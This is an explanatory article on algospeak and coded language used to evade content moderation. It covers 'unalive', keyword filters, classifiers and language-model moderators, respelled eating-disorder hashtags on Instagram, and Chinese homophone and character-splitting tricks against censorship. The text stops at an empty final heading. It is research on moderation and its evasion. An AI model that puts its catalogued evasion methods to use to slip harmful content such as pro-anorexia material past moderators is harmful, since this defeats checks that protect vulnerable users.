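# Coded language under content moderation, and what AI models learn from it

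## What coded language is and how moderation can produce it

Coded language is wording that hides its meaning from some readers but lets the intended readers recover it. On social media, much of it is a response to automated moderation, the software platforms use to find and restrict posts that break their rules. Algospeak, a blend of "algorithm" and "speak", is coded language that people use to avoid real or imagined automated moderation while staying clear to a broad audience. Well-known examples are "seggs" for sex and "unalive" for kill or die. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge collections of text that include posts written this way, and platforms now use language models for moderation too.

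### The history of "unalive"

The word "unalive" is much older than TikTok. *To unalive, or not to unalive* (2024), a post on the English-usage blog Grammarphobia, traces the adjective to 1812, when it meant "unmoved". The verb appeared in 2013 in *Ultimate Spider-Man*, a cartoon on the cable network Disney XD, where the character Deadpool proposes to "unalive" a villain because he can't say "the k-word". Memes and comics kept the joke going. The earliest TikTok example in the post dates from 10 January 2021, and the American Dialect Society chose "unalive" as its euphemism of the year for 2021.

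The linguist Adam Aleksic gave the usual explanation for this sudden success on Illinois Public Media, which is that TikTok suppresses videos in which people say "kill". Merriam-Webster even says the usage began on video platforms, among people who feared that moderators would flag or remove their posts. It may well be right about the motive, but the cartoon used the word earlier. *Among the New Words* (Hughes, Calhoun and colleagues, 2024) reports that many other euphemisms for death had likewise circulated for more than a decade before strict moderation gave people an everyday use for them.

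The replacement cycle begins when a platform penalises a word, or users come to believe that it does. Someone tries a substitute, others copy it, and soon a wide audience understands it. Once moderators understand it too, using it becomes as risky as using the original word, and people need another substitute. Daniel Klug, who co-wrote one of the first academic studies of algospeak, explained in the Press Council of South Africa's *The other side of content moderation* that a spelling such as "B00BS", with zeros for the letter o, works until TikTok catches on, which doesn't take long. People then move to new codes, images or gestures.

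There is little sign that platforms ever blocked "unalive". The Daily Beast counted nearly 10 million views for the hashtag on TikTok. In an interview with the Illinois News Bureau, the linguistic anthropologist Kendra Calhoun said that people still used the word on TikTok and that a keyword search on Twitter easily found it, while some other substitutes had faded after a brief popularity. Platforms could easily add such a conspicuous word to a blocklist. Its continued use suggests that they tolerate it, or that they never policed talk of death as bluntly as users supposed.

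### Penalties and detectors

Moderation pressure is the expected penalty for using a word plainly, which is roughly the chance of being penalized multiplied by the severity of the penalty. The most visible penalty is removal, where the platform deletes the post and may ban the account. TikTok reported removing 150 million videos between July and September 2024, and automated systems had flagged 120 million of them. Reduced reach is harder to detect. In a "shadow ban", the platform leaves a post up but shows it to few people or nobody. The author isn't notified and can only infer the penalty from falling view counts.

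Creators who live off advertising also risk demonetisation, the loss of that income. An opinion column in The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, dates YouTube's strictness to 2017, when big advertisers left after press coverage of questionable content in videos aimed at children. The company then narrowed what it counted as "advertiser-friendly", and the restrictions affected subjects from crime to mental health. Hughes and colleagues point out that users can go to prison where a state does the monitoring.

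Moderation can produce coded language even when users don't know the rules. TikTok, YouTube and Twitch publish no list of words to avoid. YouTube told the BBC that no such list exists, and Meta and TikTok said much the same, according to a BBC report republished by the Kenyan newspaper The Star (2025). Users therefore guess which words to avoid, and some also avoid related words.

How long a substitute keeps working depends on the detector. The oldest kind is the keyword filter, a program that blocks or flags text containing listed words. It matches characters without regard to meaning, so a crude filter for "ass" turns "classical" into "cl\*\*\*ical", and any substitute gets through until somebody adds it to the list. Large platforms still produce results that look like string matching. During the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, Media Matters, an American media watchdog, found that TikTok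 returned no videos for simple searches containing "WGA", the initials of the Writers Guild of America. Users saw a notice that the phrase might be associated with content that violated the guidelines. OPB's *TikTok is investigating why some users can’t write ‘Epstein’ in messages* (2026) describes a similar case in direct messages. TikTok said at the time that none of its moderation rules had changed, but people outside the company cannot tell from the result alone whether a block is a deliberate rule or a malfunction.

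A classifier is a model that assigns text to a category such as "hateful" or "allowed". Developers give it many posts that people have labelled, and training adjusts the model until its output matches the labels. The classifier can flag a threat that contains no listed word, but it learns its vocabulary from the labelled posts. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a study of coded-language detection, identifies this as a problem because people can replace a codeword once it becomes recognisable, which leaves the examples out of date.

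Platforms have begun to use general language models instead. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes the change from models trained on labelled data to models that receive the written policy itself in the prompt, the text that instructs them. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) sets the arrangement out formally. The operator joins a task instruction *I*, a policy *P* and a piece of content *C* into one prompt *q*, and the model gives a probability for each possible label *y*:

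Pr(*y* | *q*), where *q* = (*I*, *P*, *C*)

In the simplest version, *y* is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. When a new euphemism appears, the operator can add a sentence to the policy without new labels or retraining, and the model may be able to work out the meaning from context even without that addition. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) accepts that this is convenient but argues that technical limits, well-known evasion tactics and weak guardrails make the method too unstable to use alone, so operators have to add thorough evaluation and other checks.

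### Whom the wording excludes

People hid meanings in language long before online platforms existed, and these older practices are easy to confuse with algospeak. The best way to tell them apart is to ask who is not meant to understand.

*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) uses the psycholinguist Herbert Clark's distinction between the addressees of a remark and the bystanders who overhear it. In algospeak, the addressees are people and the bystander is a moderation program. The writer usually wants to reach many people, so a disguise fails if it hides the meaning from most readers as well as from the program.

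An ordinary euphemism, such as "passed away", softens a meaning that everyone understands. A dog whistle sounds harmless to outsiders but carries a second, usually hostile, meaning for insiders. *Stronger Together* (2025), a paper on hate speech research, describes the political version as a way to win support from one group without provoking an opposing one. Criminal jargon hides meaning from the police and the intended victims. A cipher hides meaning from anyone who lacks the rule or key, but a machine that has the key can read it, which is why Fillies and colleagues call algospeak an inversion of classical cryptography.

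Hughes and colleagues hold that algospeak keeps out some people as well as evading moderation, and they compare it to "anti-languages" such as thieves' cant, the old slang of English criminals, and Polari, a slang of British gay men. The comparison fits some words better than others. Almost anyone who reads "seggs" aloud will understand it, but a stranger won't know that "accountant" means sex worker. Those who use the term also value it offline because it deters questions about their work. "Camping" is harder to classify. After the US Supreme Court ended federal protection for abortion in 2022, people used it to mean helping someone reach a clinic in another state, which they might have wanted to hide from prosecutors as well as platforms. The term then became so well known that Kari Nixon of Whitworth University objected, "A code isn't a code if you tell everybody what the code is." That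 objection has much less force for algospeak that only needs to get past automated moderation.

### From leetspeak to algospeak

Disguised spelling goes back at least to the bulletin board systems of the 1980s, which were dial-up forums that predated the web. Their users developed leetspeak (from "elite"), which replaces letters with similar-looking digits and symbols, as in "H4x0r" for hacker. One theory is that they did so to get past text filters that operators had installed to discourage talk of hacking. Leetspeak also marked its users as insiders, so it is hard to tell evasion from showing off. Later, forum administrators revised their word filters to catch the common substitutions, and users changed the spelling again. In China, where the state did the censoring, people relied heavily on words that sound like the forbidden ones.

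The researcher Emily van der Nagel coined "Voldemorting" in 2018 for the habit of never naming a disliked person, after the *Harry Potter* villain whose name the other characters avoid. The term "algospeak" appears to date from 2021. It became widely known in April 2022 through a *Washington Post* article by Taylor Lorenz. The article, quoted in Language Log's *Algospeak*, explained the practice as an effort to build a "brand-safe lexicon" that would not lead platforms to remove or down-rank a post. Academic studies followed within a year or so. *You Can (Not) Say What You Want* (Steen, Yurechko and Klug, 2023) presented algospeak as a way for TikTok creators to get round restrictions they considered unjust.

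Platform technology also shaped the vocabulary. Some users wrote "le$bian" to avoid a word they thought TikTok penalised. Text-to-speech software read this aloud as "le dollar bean", and people adopted the misreading as a word. Calhoun and Fawcett, in *They Edited Out her Nip Nops*, found that TikTok users also used self-censored forms in posts that ran little risk of censorship, as jokes, social commentary or signs of political allegiance.

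### Replacement without a moderator

People keep replacing their words for unpleasant things even when nobody moderates their speech. They come to associate a polite word with the thing it names, start to find it crude, and adopt a new one. The linguist Sharon Henderson Taylor described this "euphemism cycle" in 1974, though it is now better known by Steven Pinker's term, the "euphemism treadmill". "Toilet" was once a polite replacement for "house-of-office", which had replaced "privy-house". English speakers have since moved on to "bathroom" and "restroom". Doctors went from "venereal disease" to "VD", then "STD", then "STI".

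Firoozfar and colleagues relate the turnover of codewords to this treadmill, but the causes differ. A word on the treadmill fails when its audience associates it too closely with the thing it names. Algospeak depends on that association and fails when the moderator makes it too. Both processes produce a series of short-lived words for the same awkward subject, so a high rate of replacement is poor evidence of moderation. Hughes and colleagues describe another cause in drug slang, where dealers have to coin new terms because companies keep using the old ones to sell things.

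"Unalive" now seems to be on the euphemism treadmill too. Aleksic told CNN in 2024 that schoolchildren were using it because it made death easier to talk about, not because they were thinking of a ban. He told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that teachers were receiving essays about Hamlet "unaliving himself". The word also appeared on a placard at a Seattle museum, where no content filter applied, which said that the singer Kurt Cobain had "un-alived himself".

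### Terms for models and tests

Linguists call "unalive" a neologism, which is a new word or an old word with a new meaning. Neologisms are one part of vocabulary drift, the change over time in the words people use for a subject and in what those words mean.

A language model learns most of its vocabulary in pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text from a very large corpus. After enough examples, it will give "himself" a high probability as the next word after "Hamlet considers unaliving". The model reads and writes in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, so it might process "unalive" as "un" followed by "alive". Its training cutoff is the date after which no text entered its training data. A model with a cutoff of December 2020 could have been trained on Deadpool's joke but not on the TikTok posts that followed. Static benchmarks, which are fixed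 sets of test items and labels that researchers reuse unchanged, also become dated as language and models change. A benchmark of posts about suicide from 2019 will still test "kill myself" in 2026 but will contain few examples of "unalive myself".

Most results on detection come as precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that are correct; recall is the share of target items that the detector finds. F1 combines them as a harmonic mean, on a scale from 0 to 1:

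F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Firoozfar and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mark the coded phrases in 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts. The prompt included four worked examples but no list of disguises. Of the phrases the model marked, 79.1% matched one that human annotators had marked (precision), but it found only 48.3% of the annotators' phrases (recall). The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.599.

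F1 also depends on how common the target is. In the same collection, 44.8% of posts contained coded language, so a program that flagged every post would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.448 and an F1 of about 0.62.

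## Telling whether moderation produced a coded term

A detector can find coded language without showing why the writer used it. There are four rival explanations. The first is actual enforcement, where a platform penalises the plain word and people replace it to escape the penalty. The second is believed enforcement, where people replace the word because they fear a penalty that may not exist. The third is group identity, where people use a term to show that they belong. The fourth is imitation or fashion, where people pick up a term because others use it and it sounds funny, gentle or normal.

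A term's origin and its spread can have different causes. "Unalive" began as a cartoon joke, not as a response to moderation, but moderation may still explain why so many people started using it in 2021. Moderation's role depends on whether people would have used the term as much if platforms hadn't restricted the plain word.

| Explanation | When use rises | Where the term is common | After the platform relaxes the rule |
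|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enforcement | Soon after penalties begin | On platforms that penalise the plain word | The plain word returns once users notice |
| Believed enforcement | After rumours, warnings or press coverage | On platforms with a reputation for strictness | Little changes until users hear the news and trust it |
| Group identity | As the group grows or sets itself apart | Wherever the group gathers, moderated or not | Little changes; members drop the term if outsiders adopt it |
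| Imitation or fashion | After popular people or posts use it | Wherever their audience goes, including offline | Little changes; the term fades when it sounds stale |

Timing is the weakest test because a new rule usually attracts press coverage, so real penalties and the fear of them begin at about the same time. Comparing platforms works better if similar people use both. Relaxing a rule can show whether enforcement is what keeps a term in use today. But if the term survives, any of the other three explanations could be the reason, and real penalties may still have led people to adopt it in the first place.

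### Instagram's restrictions on eating-disorder hashtags

The best evidence for actual enforcement comes from Instagram. In early 2012, after a Huffington Post exposé of Tumblr blogs that promoted extreme thinness, Instagram blocked searches for several hashtags that encouraged eating disorders and put warnings on others. In *#thyghgapp*, Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) studied what happened next, using about 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014.

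The researchers couldn't search for the blocked tags, so they started from nine related tags that still worked. They listed 72 tags that appeared alongside those nine and used them to collect 6.5 million posts, after excluding posts about recovery. Of the 200 most popular tags in this collection, 17 were restricted in some way. The researchers then looked for respellings of those 17 and, after checking them by hand, had 672. Just over half of the final 2.4 million posts contained a respelled tag and none of the originals, so people were mostly replacing the restricted tags, not just adding to them.

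Posts with respelled tags also drew more engagement. The most committed members may have been the ones who respelled their tags, so this difference doesn't show that the restrictions backfired. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) reanalysed the same data with a model that accounted for differences in members' popularity. It measured each respelling by its edit distance, the number of letters inserted, deleted or replaced to get from the original to the variant. The two respellings in the paper's title have distances of 1 and 2. Posts with more distant spellings got more likes, but the gain was tiny (0.013 on the logarithm of likes for each extra edit), and there was no significant difference in comments.

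*Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) compares discussions of eating disorders on X, Reddit and TikTok and finds that weaker moderation, as on X, allowed toxic echo chambers to form and amplify pro-anorexia talk. So lively engagement doesn't mean that the community would have been healthier without restrictions.

For attribution, the most useful part of the 2017 paper is a comparison with Twitter, which hadn't restricted these tags. Let *I* be the share of Instagram posts on the subject that contain a respelled tag, and *T* the same share on Twitter. If the two shares would have moved in parallel without the ban, its effect is:

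effect = (*I* after − *I* before) − (*T* after − *T* before)

Stewart and colleagues tested each platform separately and didn't subtract Twitter's change from Instagram's, but they report the numbers needed to do so. On Instagram the share rose by 13.1 percentage points after the ban. On Twitter it changed by 3.4 points, which was not statistically significant. The sign of the test statistic suggests that Twitter's share fell, which would make the effect 16.5 points. If it rose, the effect would be 9.7 points.

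Over the whole period, 51.9% of the Instagram posts had a respelled tag, compared with 15.0% of 4,043 tweets. The Twitter respellings were also much simpler. Only 23 of the 608 tweets with a respelled tag had a variant more than one edit from the original.

The difference between Instagram and Twitter in the level of respelling is less reliable evidence than the rise over time. The researchers searched Twitter for respellings they had found on Instagram, so they would have missed any that only Twitter users had invented. On Instagram, they could reach posts with blocked tags only through other tags, which may have inflated the share of respellings. These faults affect the rise less, although the Twitter sample starts only three months before the estimated date of the ban. The rise is good evidence that the ban, or users' knowledge of it, produced much of the respelling.

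Identity may also have influenced the spellings. Members used the spellings furthest from the original in their first ten weeks, then drifted back towards ordinary ones. Stewart and colleagues suggest that newcomers may have wanted to prove they belonged, or to claim a tag as their own. But some "newcomers" may have been banned users returning with new accounts, which would make the pattern another effect of enforcement.

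Users can also evade enforcement without a coded term. *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) describes users who later avoided hashtags and other textual clues altogether. If researchers counted only respellings, they would mistake this change for a decline in evasion.

### What TikTok creators report

Hashtag counts don't show what people were thinking when they used a term, so Steen and colleagues asked TikTok creators. In June 2022 they compiled 70 algospeak terms from news articles and social media posts, searched TikTok for each one, and contacted 198 creators who had used them. Nineteen agreed to an interview, fifteen of them in the United States, two in Britain and two in Canada.

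The searches for two puns on suicide and a respelling of "weed" returned no videos, only a reminder of TikTok's guidelines or a crisis helpline. TikTok evidently recognised those codes in searches, but this doesn't show how it treated videos that contained them.

The creators described many penalties. One creator, who made educational videos about sexual assault, said that TikTok flagged a video for harassment because it contained the word "harassment", while a version with the word partly censored stayed up. All 19 reported fewer problems when they used algospeak, and 12 thought that TikTok gradually learned the codes. But the researchers recruited only people who already used algospeak, so the study excluded creators who had used plain words without trouble and never adopted it.

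Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023), in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, used the same interviews to separate penalties TikTok had announced from penalties creators had inferred. TikTok had notified at least 11 of the 19 creators of a specific violation, such as bullying or nudity. Five believed TikTok had shadow-banned them. About three others doubted such stories and thought creators might be blaming shadow bans for videos that had merely done badly; one called algospeak a "hyper-paranoid kind of language". Five said their audiences found algospeak funny, which is a reason to keep using it whatever the rules are.

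A notice proves that TikTok penalised a video, but not that a particular word was the reason. Research on other systems gives some support to the creators' suspicions. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of automated moderation on the streaming site Twitch, cites an evaluation of ready-made moderation services, which found that the services often relied on identity words such as "black" and were too strict with educational posts and reclaimed slurs.

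### Fear without a rule

In August 2025, thousands of people posted about a fictional music festival in Los Angeles as code for protests against immigration raids, because they thought platforms were hiding news of the protests. BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) quotes Aleksic as saying there was no evidence of this. Viewers enjoyed being in on the secret, so the coded videos got more engagement and reached more people. Users then took the coded videos' popularity as proof that platforms were censoring videos that mentioned the protests openly.

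Because of this feedback, posting plain and coded versions of the same video and comparing their views is not a reliable test. *TikTok language’s impact on the way we discuss serious issues is dangerous*, an article in the Canadian student newspaper The Martlet, summarises Aleksic's argument that emoji and unexpected wording are simply more interesting to viewers. A fair test would have to measure how often the platform offered each version to people before their reactions could affect its reach.

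The platforms' own statements don't establish whether moderation produced a term. TikTok, Meta and YouTube told the BBC that they suppress posts only for breaking published guidelines, and that they always notify the user. Yet documents leaked in 2019 showed that TikTok had told moderators to suppress content from users who were "ugly", poor, disabled or LGBTQ+. TikTok called this a blunt measure against bullying and said it had ended. A platform could also truthfully deny having a list of banned words, because a classifier can reduce the reach of a whole subject without one.

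The technology blogger Dash (2026), in *We are going to kill “unalive”*, points out that false beliefs about forbidden words are hard to correct because nobody wants to risk using the words, so nobody learns that they were safe. Dash gives the example of online discussion of a rape case at Cornell University, in which people routinely wrote "grape" or used the grape emoji. Dash blames the platforms for most of this, but accepts that some people want a gentler word or a bit of ironic distance. The habit also means that people who filter out upsetting subjects see these posts, because their filters no longer catch them.

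Imitation explains the spread to places with no such rules. The New Statesman (2023) complained that adults and Twitter users were adopting these euphemisms even though Twitter didn't police their wording. Dash has heard people say "he unalived himself" aloud, and Aleksic gives similar examples from schoolchildren's essays. No platform can penalise a conversation or an essay, so people who use the word there must have another reason. *Algospeak as Register-Potential* (2026) proposes that algospeak is becoming a register, a style of language tied to a particular setting. New users could learn it without thinking of any specific penalty.

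### When a platform relaxes its rules

A policy change at Meta offers a possible natural experiment. Meta openly suppressed political content between 2023 and 2025, then reversed the policy after Donald Trump's second inauguration. If real penalties had sustained political algospeak on Meta's platforms, plain wording should have increased there after the reversal, relative to platforms whose rules stayed the same.

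The BBC News report doesn't measure this, and only suggests that coded wording might conceivably have worked while the restriction lasted. The "music festival" posts appeared months after the reversal, which fits belief or habit better than a current Meta rule. But the video the report describes was on TikTok, where Meta's decision didn't apply. Ariana Jasmine Afshar, an activist creator who also posted about the "festival", didn't know whether the code made any difference. Instagram had even contacted her the year before to congratulate her on her work.

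A proper test could use the same subtraction as the comparison of Instagram and Twitter. It would need a comparison platform because an inauguration changes political talk on every platform. It would also need to run for many months, since users have to hear about the new policy and decide to trust it. Researchers would have to collect posts before moderators could delete them, because deleting only plain posts raises the share of coded posts even if nobody changes their wording. That share falls again when the deletions stop.

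### Codes that mark membership

Far-right slang is harder to attribute to moderation, because the same code can show membership and hide hostility from moderators. *Lexical laundering* (2026), by the extremism researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, examines how antisemitic slang moves from the forum 4chan into mainstream feeds. The title refers to fringe vocabulary that enters mainstream discussion while keeping its extreme meaning for insiders. As a word spreads, its users can more easily deny to outsiders that they intend that meaning. The study uses a large dataset from several platforms to follow four cases, two antisemitic and two neutral.

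4chan is a permissive forum, so people who coin slang there have little to fear from its moderators, and identity better explains why they coin it. Moderation may still affect which words succeed elsewhere, because a mainstream platform is more likely to remove an open slur than a word that looks harmless. Moderation would then be selecting codes that it didn't produce. The neutral cases are a useful check on this idea, since moderators have no obvious reason to favour or hinder them. ISD concludes that the process creates new terms faster than blocklists can catch them.

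*Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025), from the online extremism research network VOX-Pol, looks at how people use such codes in the comments on one TikTok video. The Daily Mail video, about Elon Musk's speech and controversial gesture at Trump's inauguration, had 131,000 comments. VOX-Pol contributors Francesca Gentile and Isabella Gomez O'Keefe collected comments by hand and sorted them into praise for Musk, international responses, "us versus them" remarks, and far-right coded language.

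Some commenters explained to others how to use the codes correctly. This fits well with the idea that people use the codes to signal group identity, because someone who only wanted to escape moderation would have little reason to explain them publicly. But Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe also say that the codes help extremists evade moderation, and a study of one video on one platform can't show how much each motive contributes.

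### Attributing "unalive" to a cause

The evidence suggests a procedure of six steps, which "unalive" can illustrate.

1. **Date the word and its surge.** The verb appeared in 2013 and had reached TikTok by January 2021. By April 2022 it was common in online videos, according to the *Washington Post* article that Language Log quotes. Moderation on TikTok therefore didn't coin it, but could have spread it.

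2. **Find out how the platform treated the plain word.** Researchers can post matched texts that differ only in that word and record removals, notices and reach. They can also collect data from volunteers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, describes how the collective Tracking Exposed combined browser plugins with automated tests to learn what platforms promote or demote. But an audit today can't recover the rules that TikTok applied to "kill" and "suicide" in 2021, so this step fails for the period that matters most.

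3. **Date the belief in a penalty.** Old advice posts, complaints and news stories can show when users began to worry. One creator told Steen and colleagues in 2022 that TikTok moderated anything about death or violence, and that "unaliving" was a way round this. The fear was real by then, but a handful of interviews can't show whether it came before the surge.

4. **Compare platforms.** The right measure is the coded word's share of all references to killing or suicide, on TikTok and on a platform with looser rules. Finding "unalive" on Twitter shows only that it spread there. Researchers would need the plain references as well, including spoken ones and those that moderators removed, and public searches don't supply them.

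5. **Look for use where no penalty is possible.** Here the evidence is good, if anecdotal, as the conversations, school essays and museum placard show.

6. **Follow the word after a rule changes.** Meta's reversal is a poor test, because it concerned political content and "unalive" is mainly associated with TikTok. This step needs a dated change in how a platform treats talk of death.

Fear of moderation probably explains much of the surge in "unalive", whether or not TikTok was penalising "kill" at the time. Imitation and euphemism better explain its use offline today. Group identity probably matters little, since most people who grew up online know the word. The explanation for the surge is the least certain of these. Testing it would require an archive of TikTok captions and transcripts from 2020 to 2022 that includes the videos TikTok later removed.

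## Coded language under Chinese censorship

The Chinese state requires companies to remove forbidden content and punishes those that don't. Penalties therefore certainly exist in China, whereas with "unalive" the hardest thing to establish is whether TikTok ever penalised the plain word. It is still hard to say which pressure produced a particular coded word in China, because political censorship, advertising law, platform rules and rumour all affect the same users.

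### Why written Chinese offers so many substitutes

A Chinese character usually stands for one syllable and has its own meaning, and Mandarin has far more characters than syllables. *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions* (Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert, 2015) counted 12,166 distinct characters in posts from Weibo, a Chinese counterpart of Twitter, but only 419 sounds, ignoring tones, or about 29 characters per sound. A writer can therefore replace a forbidden word with characters that sound like it but mean something else, and readers can recover the word by sounding it out.

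The classic example is "river crab" (河蟹, *héxiè*), which is pronounced like "harmony" (和谐, *héxié*) except for the tone. The government's slogan was a "harmonious society", so users began to call deleted posts "harmonised", and then "river-crabbed".

Other substitutes rely on shape. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) mentions players of the online game *World of Warcraft* who wrote "eye field" (目田) because the word for freedom (自由) was banned. The two look almost the same, but "eye field" lacks the small strokes at the top. Writers can also split a character into its parts. Readers can put the parts back together without special training because splitting characters is an everyday habit in China, where people called Li explain their surname (李) as "wood" (木) over "child" (子).

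A newer kind of substitute replaces a character with the first letter of its romanised spelling. Chinese children learn pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, and most people type with it. If a caption gives the word for police (警察, *jǐngchá*) as "j察", readers can easily infer the missing character from the remaining one and the context, but a keyword filter for 警察 won't match it.

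### Grass mud horse, May 35th and rice bunny

The "grass mud horse" (草泥马, *cǎonímǎ*) is an imaginary animal, usually drawn as an alpaca, whose name sounds like an obscene insult about the listener's mother. It appeared in a hoax entry in a Chinese web encyclopedia in early 2009, during a government campaign against vulgar content online. Many users thought the campaign was also an excuse to remove political criticism. A video with a cheerful children's song then told how the grass mud horses defeated the river crabs that had invaded their grassland. The joke was that censors who banned it would have to ban a story about an alpaca. Censors soon moved against the song, but the animal had already become a mascot for opponents of censorship.

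"May 35th" refers to 4 June 1989, when the army killed protesters in Beijing around Tiananmen Square. Chinese speakers usually call the event "six-four", after the date, and censors suppress that name most heavily around the anniversary. May has 31 days, so a 35th of May would fall on 4 June. The term doesn't depend on the Chinese writing system, and censors can work it out as easily as anyone else who knows the history. Weibo eventually blocked searches for it. People tried other calculations, such as "eight squared" for 64, and censors learned those too.

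In January 2018, a former student publicly accused a professor in Beijing of sexual harassment, and other women began to post their own accounts. When platforms restricted the #MeToo hashtag, users wrote "rice bunny" (米兔, *mǐtù*), which sounds like the English "me too", or posted rice bowl and rabbit emoji. Platforms later removed many posts that used the pun as well. The pun still became a common Chinese name for the movement, and by then it no longer concealed the topic.

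### How the state and companies divide the work

King and colleagues describe three layers of control. The "Great Firewall" blocks whole foreign websites, such as Facebook. Keyword filters stop some posts before they appear. Human censors then read the posts that get through and delete those they find objectionable.

Companies do much of the censoring themselves. The government can fine a site or shut it down for failing to follow the censorship guidelines, so each site hires its own censors, up to 1,000 of them according to the paper. The state added an estimated 20,000 to 50,000 internet police and monitors. Companies have good reason to delete too much, because missing a banned post could put them out of business, while wrongly deleting a post does them little harm.

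Censorship has since grown. Cowhig (2026), in *2026*, translates an article by Zhuang Rongwen, a deputy head of the Communist Party's propaganda department, which reports that from 2021 to 2025 the authorities ran more than 60 special campaigns, removed 828 million items and acted against 170 million accounts. The totals cover all "illegal and undesirable information", so they don't show how much of it was coded.

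### What the censors deleted

King and colleagues wanted to know what the censors were trying to prevent. They used software to download posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors could delete them, and then checked repeatedly which had disappeared. The sample covered 85 topics, from the artist and dissident Ai Weiwei to a popular video game. Censors deleted about 13% of all posts, usually within a day.

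The political sensitivity of a topic turned out to be a poor guide. Censors deleted 24% of posts on the topics that the researchers had rated most sensitive and 16% on those they had rated least sensitive. The researchers then looked at 87 bursts, or sudden spikes in the number of posts on a topic, and identified the event behind each one. For every burst they calculated:

censorship magnitude = % deleted during the burst − % deleted outside bursts

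"How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression" (2013) compared the share of social media posts censored during bursts of discussion with the share censored at other times. On average, the share was 27 percentage points higher during bursts about events that could bring people together outside government control, such as protests. It was 1 point lower for government policies and 4 points lower for other news. Posts that criticised the state were no more likely to disappear than posts that supported it. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, a false rumour that iodised salt protected against radiation led to panic buying in Zhejiang province, and censors heavily deleted posts about it even though the rumour was not political. The other main targets were pornography and criticism of the censors.

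If censors were targeting events, coded wording should have helped little once a person had read the post. King and colleagues make this argument, but they couldn't test it with their data. They collected posts by searching for keywords, so they would usually have missed posts that replaced those keywords with a code. They also left out Weibo and other microblogs, and they couldn't observe posts that a filter had blocked in advance or that people had been too frightened to write. Their evidence dates from 2011, when people still did most of the reading for censorship.

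### Homophones on Weibo

Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues tested whether disguised wording affected censorship on Weibo. They took 608 posts that Weibo had previously censored and posted each one twice from new accounts, once as written and once with homophones in place of the sensitive words. They then monitored the posts for 48 hours.

Weibo published 94.7% of the posts altered with homophones and 90.8% of the originals, a statistically significant difference. By the end, 55.4% of the altered posts and 53.6% of the originals were still visible, and the difference in censorship was not significant. Among the posts that Weibo removed, the altered ones had lasted 3.94 hours on average and the originals 1.3 hours.

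This threefold difference is weak evidence of how much longer a disguise keeps a post online. The averages include only the 177 altered posts and 31 originals that disappeared while the accounts that posted them were still active. Another 195 originals and 62 altered posts vanished in other ways, including when Weibo shut down the account. The new accounts also had no followers, and many of the posts were about old news, which may be why more than half of the originals survived. The result is still consistent with a system in which a filter misses altered posts and a later check catches them.

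Even a few hours can matter during a protest, when most deletions happen within a day. Weibo can't simply block every homophone, because many are ordinary strings of characters. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues estimated that doing so for 422 sensitive terms would block about 20 million unrelated posts a day, roughly a fifth of the platform's traffic. But their estimate assumes a keyword filter, and a language model could let most of those posts through.

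### Altered captions in film recaps

The largest study of everyday algospeak in Chinese, *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026), examined 200,913 film recaps, videos in which a narrator retells the plot of a film over clips from it. They came from 96 YouTube channels, 73 of which also operated on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, usually with a much larger audience there. Film recaps are useful for studying algospeak because their plots are full of crime and violence and the narration appears on screen as captions. Creators typically say the plain word aloud and disguise it only in the caption.

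Zhao looked for altered words in the captions without comparing them with the sound. Software read the captions from the picture, and a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, picked out words in which Latin letters had replaced Chinese characters and guessed the originals. Zhao then checked the guesses by hand, going back to the full caption or the video where the meaning was doubtful. The resulting dictionary of 2,067 altered terms leaves out emoji, homophones, split characters and skipped words, so the study gives a minimum for coded language in these videos.

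About 80% of the channels altered words at least sometimes, but only 15% of the videos contained an altered term. For each topic, Zhao calculated an alteration rate:

alteration rate = altered uses / (altered uses + plain uses)

Creators disguised words about killing most often, at a rate of 5.5%. For all topics combined, the rate was 2.7%, so even the words that creators sometimes disguised appeared in plain form about 97% of the time. Most creators evidently didn't think that a single plain word would ruin a video. However, about 30% of channels altered more than a tenth of the listed words they used.

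| Topic | Altered uses | Rate, all videos | Rate, videos with an embedded ad | Rate, same-day videos without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 20,802 | 5.5% | 3.6% | 6.5% |
| Death | 18,097 | 3.2% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Superlatives | 10,082 | 1.8% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Police | 8,391 | 3.2% | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Weapons | 6,022 | 3.5% | 2.4% | 5.8% |
| Poison and drugs | 4,693 | 4.3% | 2.6% | 5.4% |
| Blood | 3,495 | 2.4% | 3.4% | 2.9% |

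An English-speaking TikTok user would expect film-recap creators on Douyin to disguise words about violence and death, but would be surprised that they also disguised superlatives. China's advertising law forbids absolute claims such as "the best" or "the first", and after the authorities had penalised many online merchants, platforms wrote the ban into their own rules. The creators disguised "first" even though film recaps are not advertisements. They also disguised "last" (最后) and "ultimately" (最终), which make no claim about any product but begin with the character for "most" (最). They seem to have assumed that a crude filter matched single characters, whether or not Douyin used one.

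### Guessing at the creators' motives

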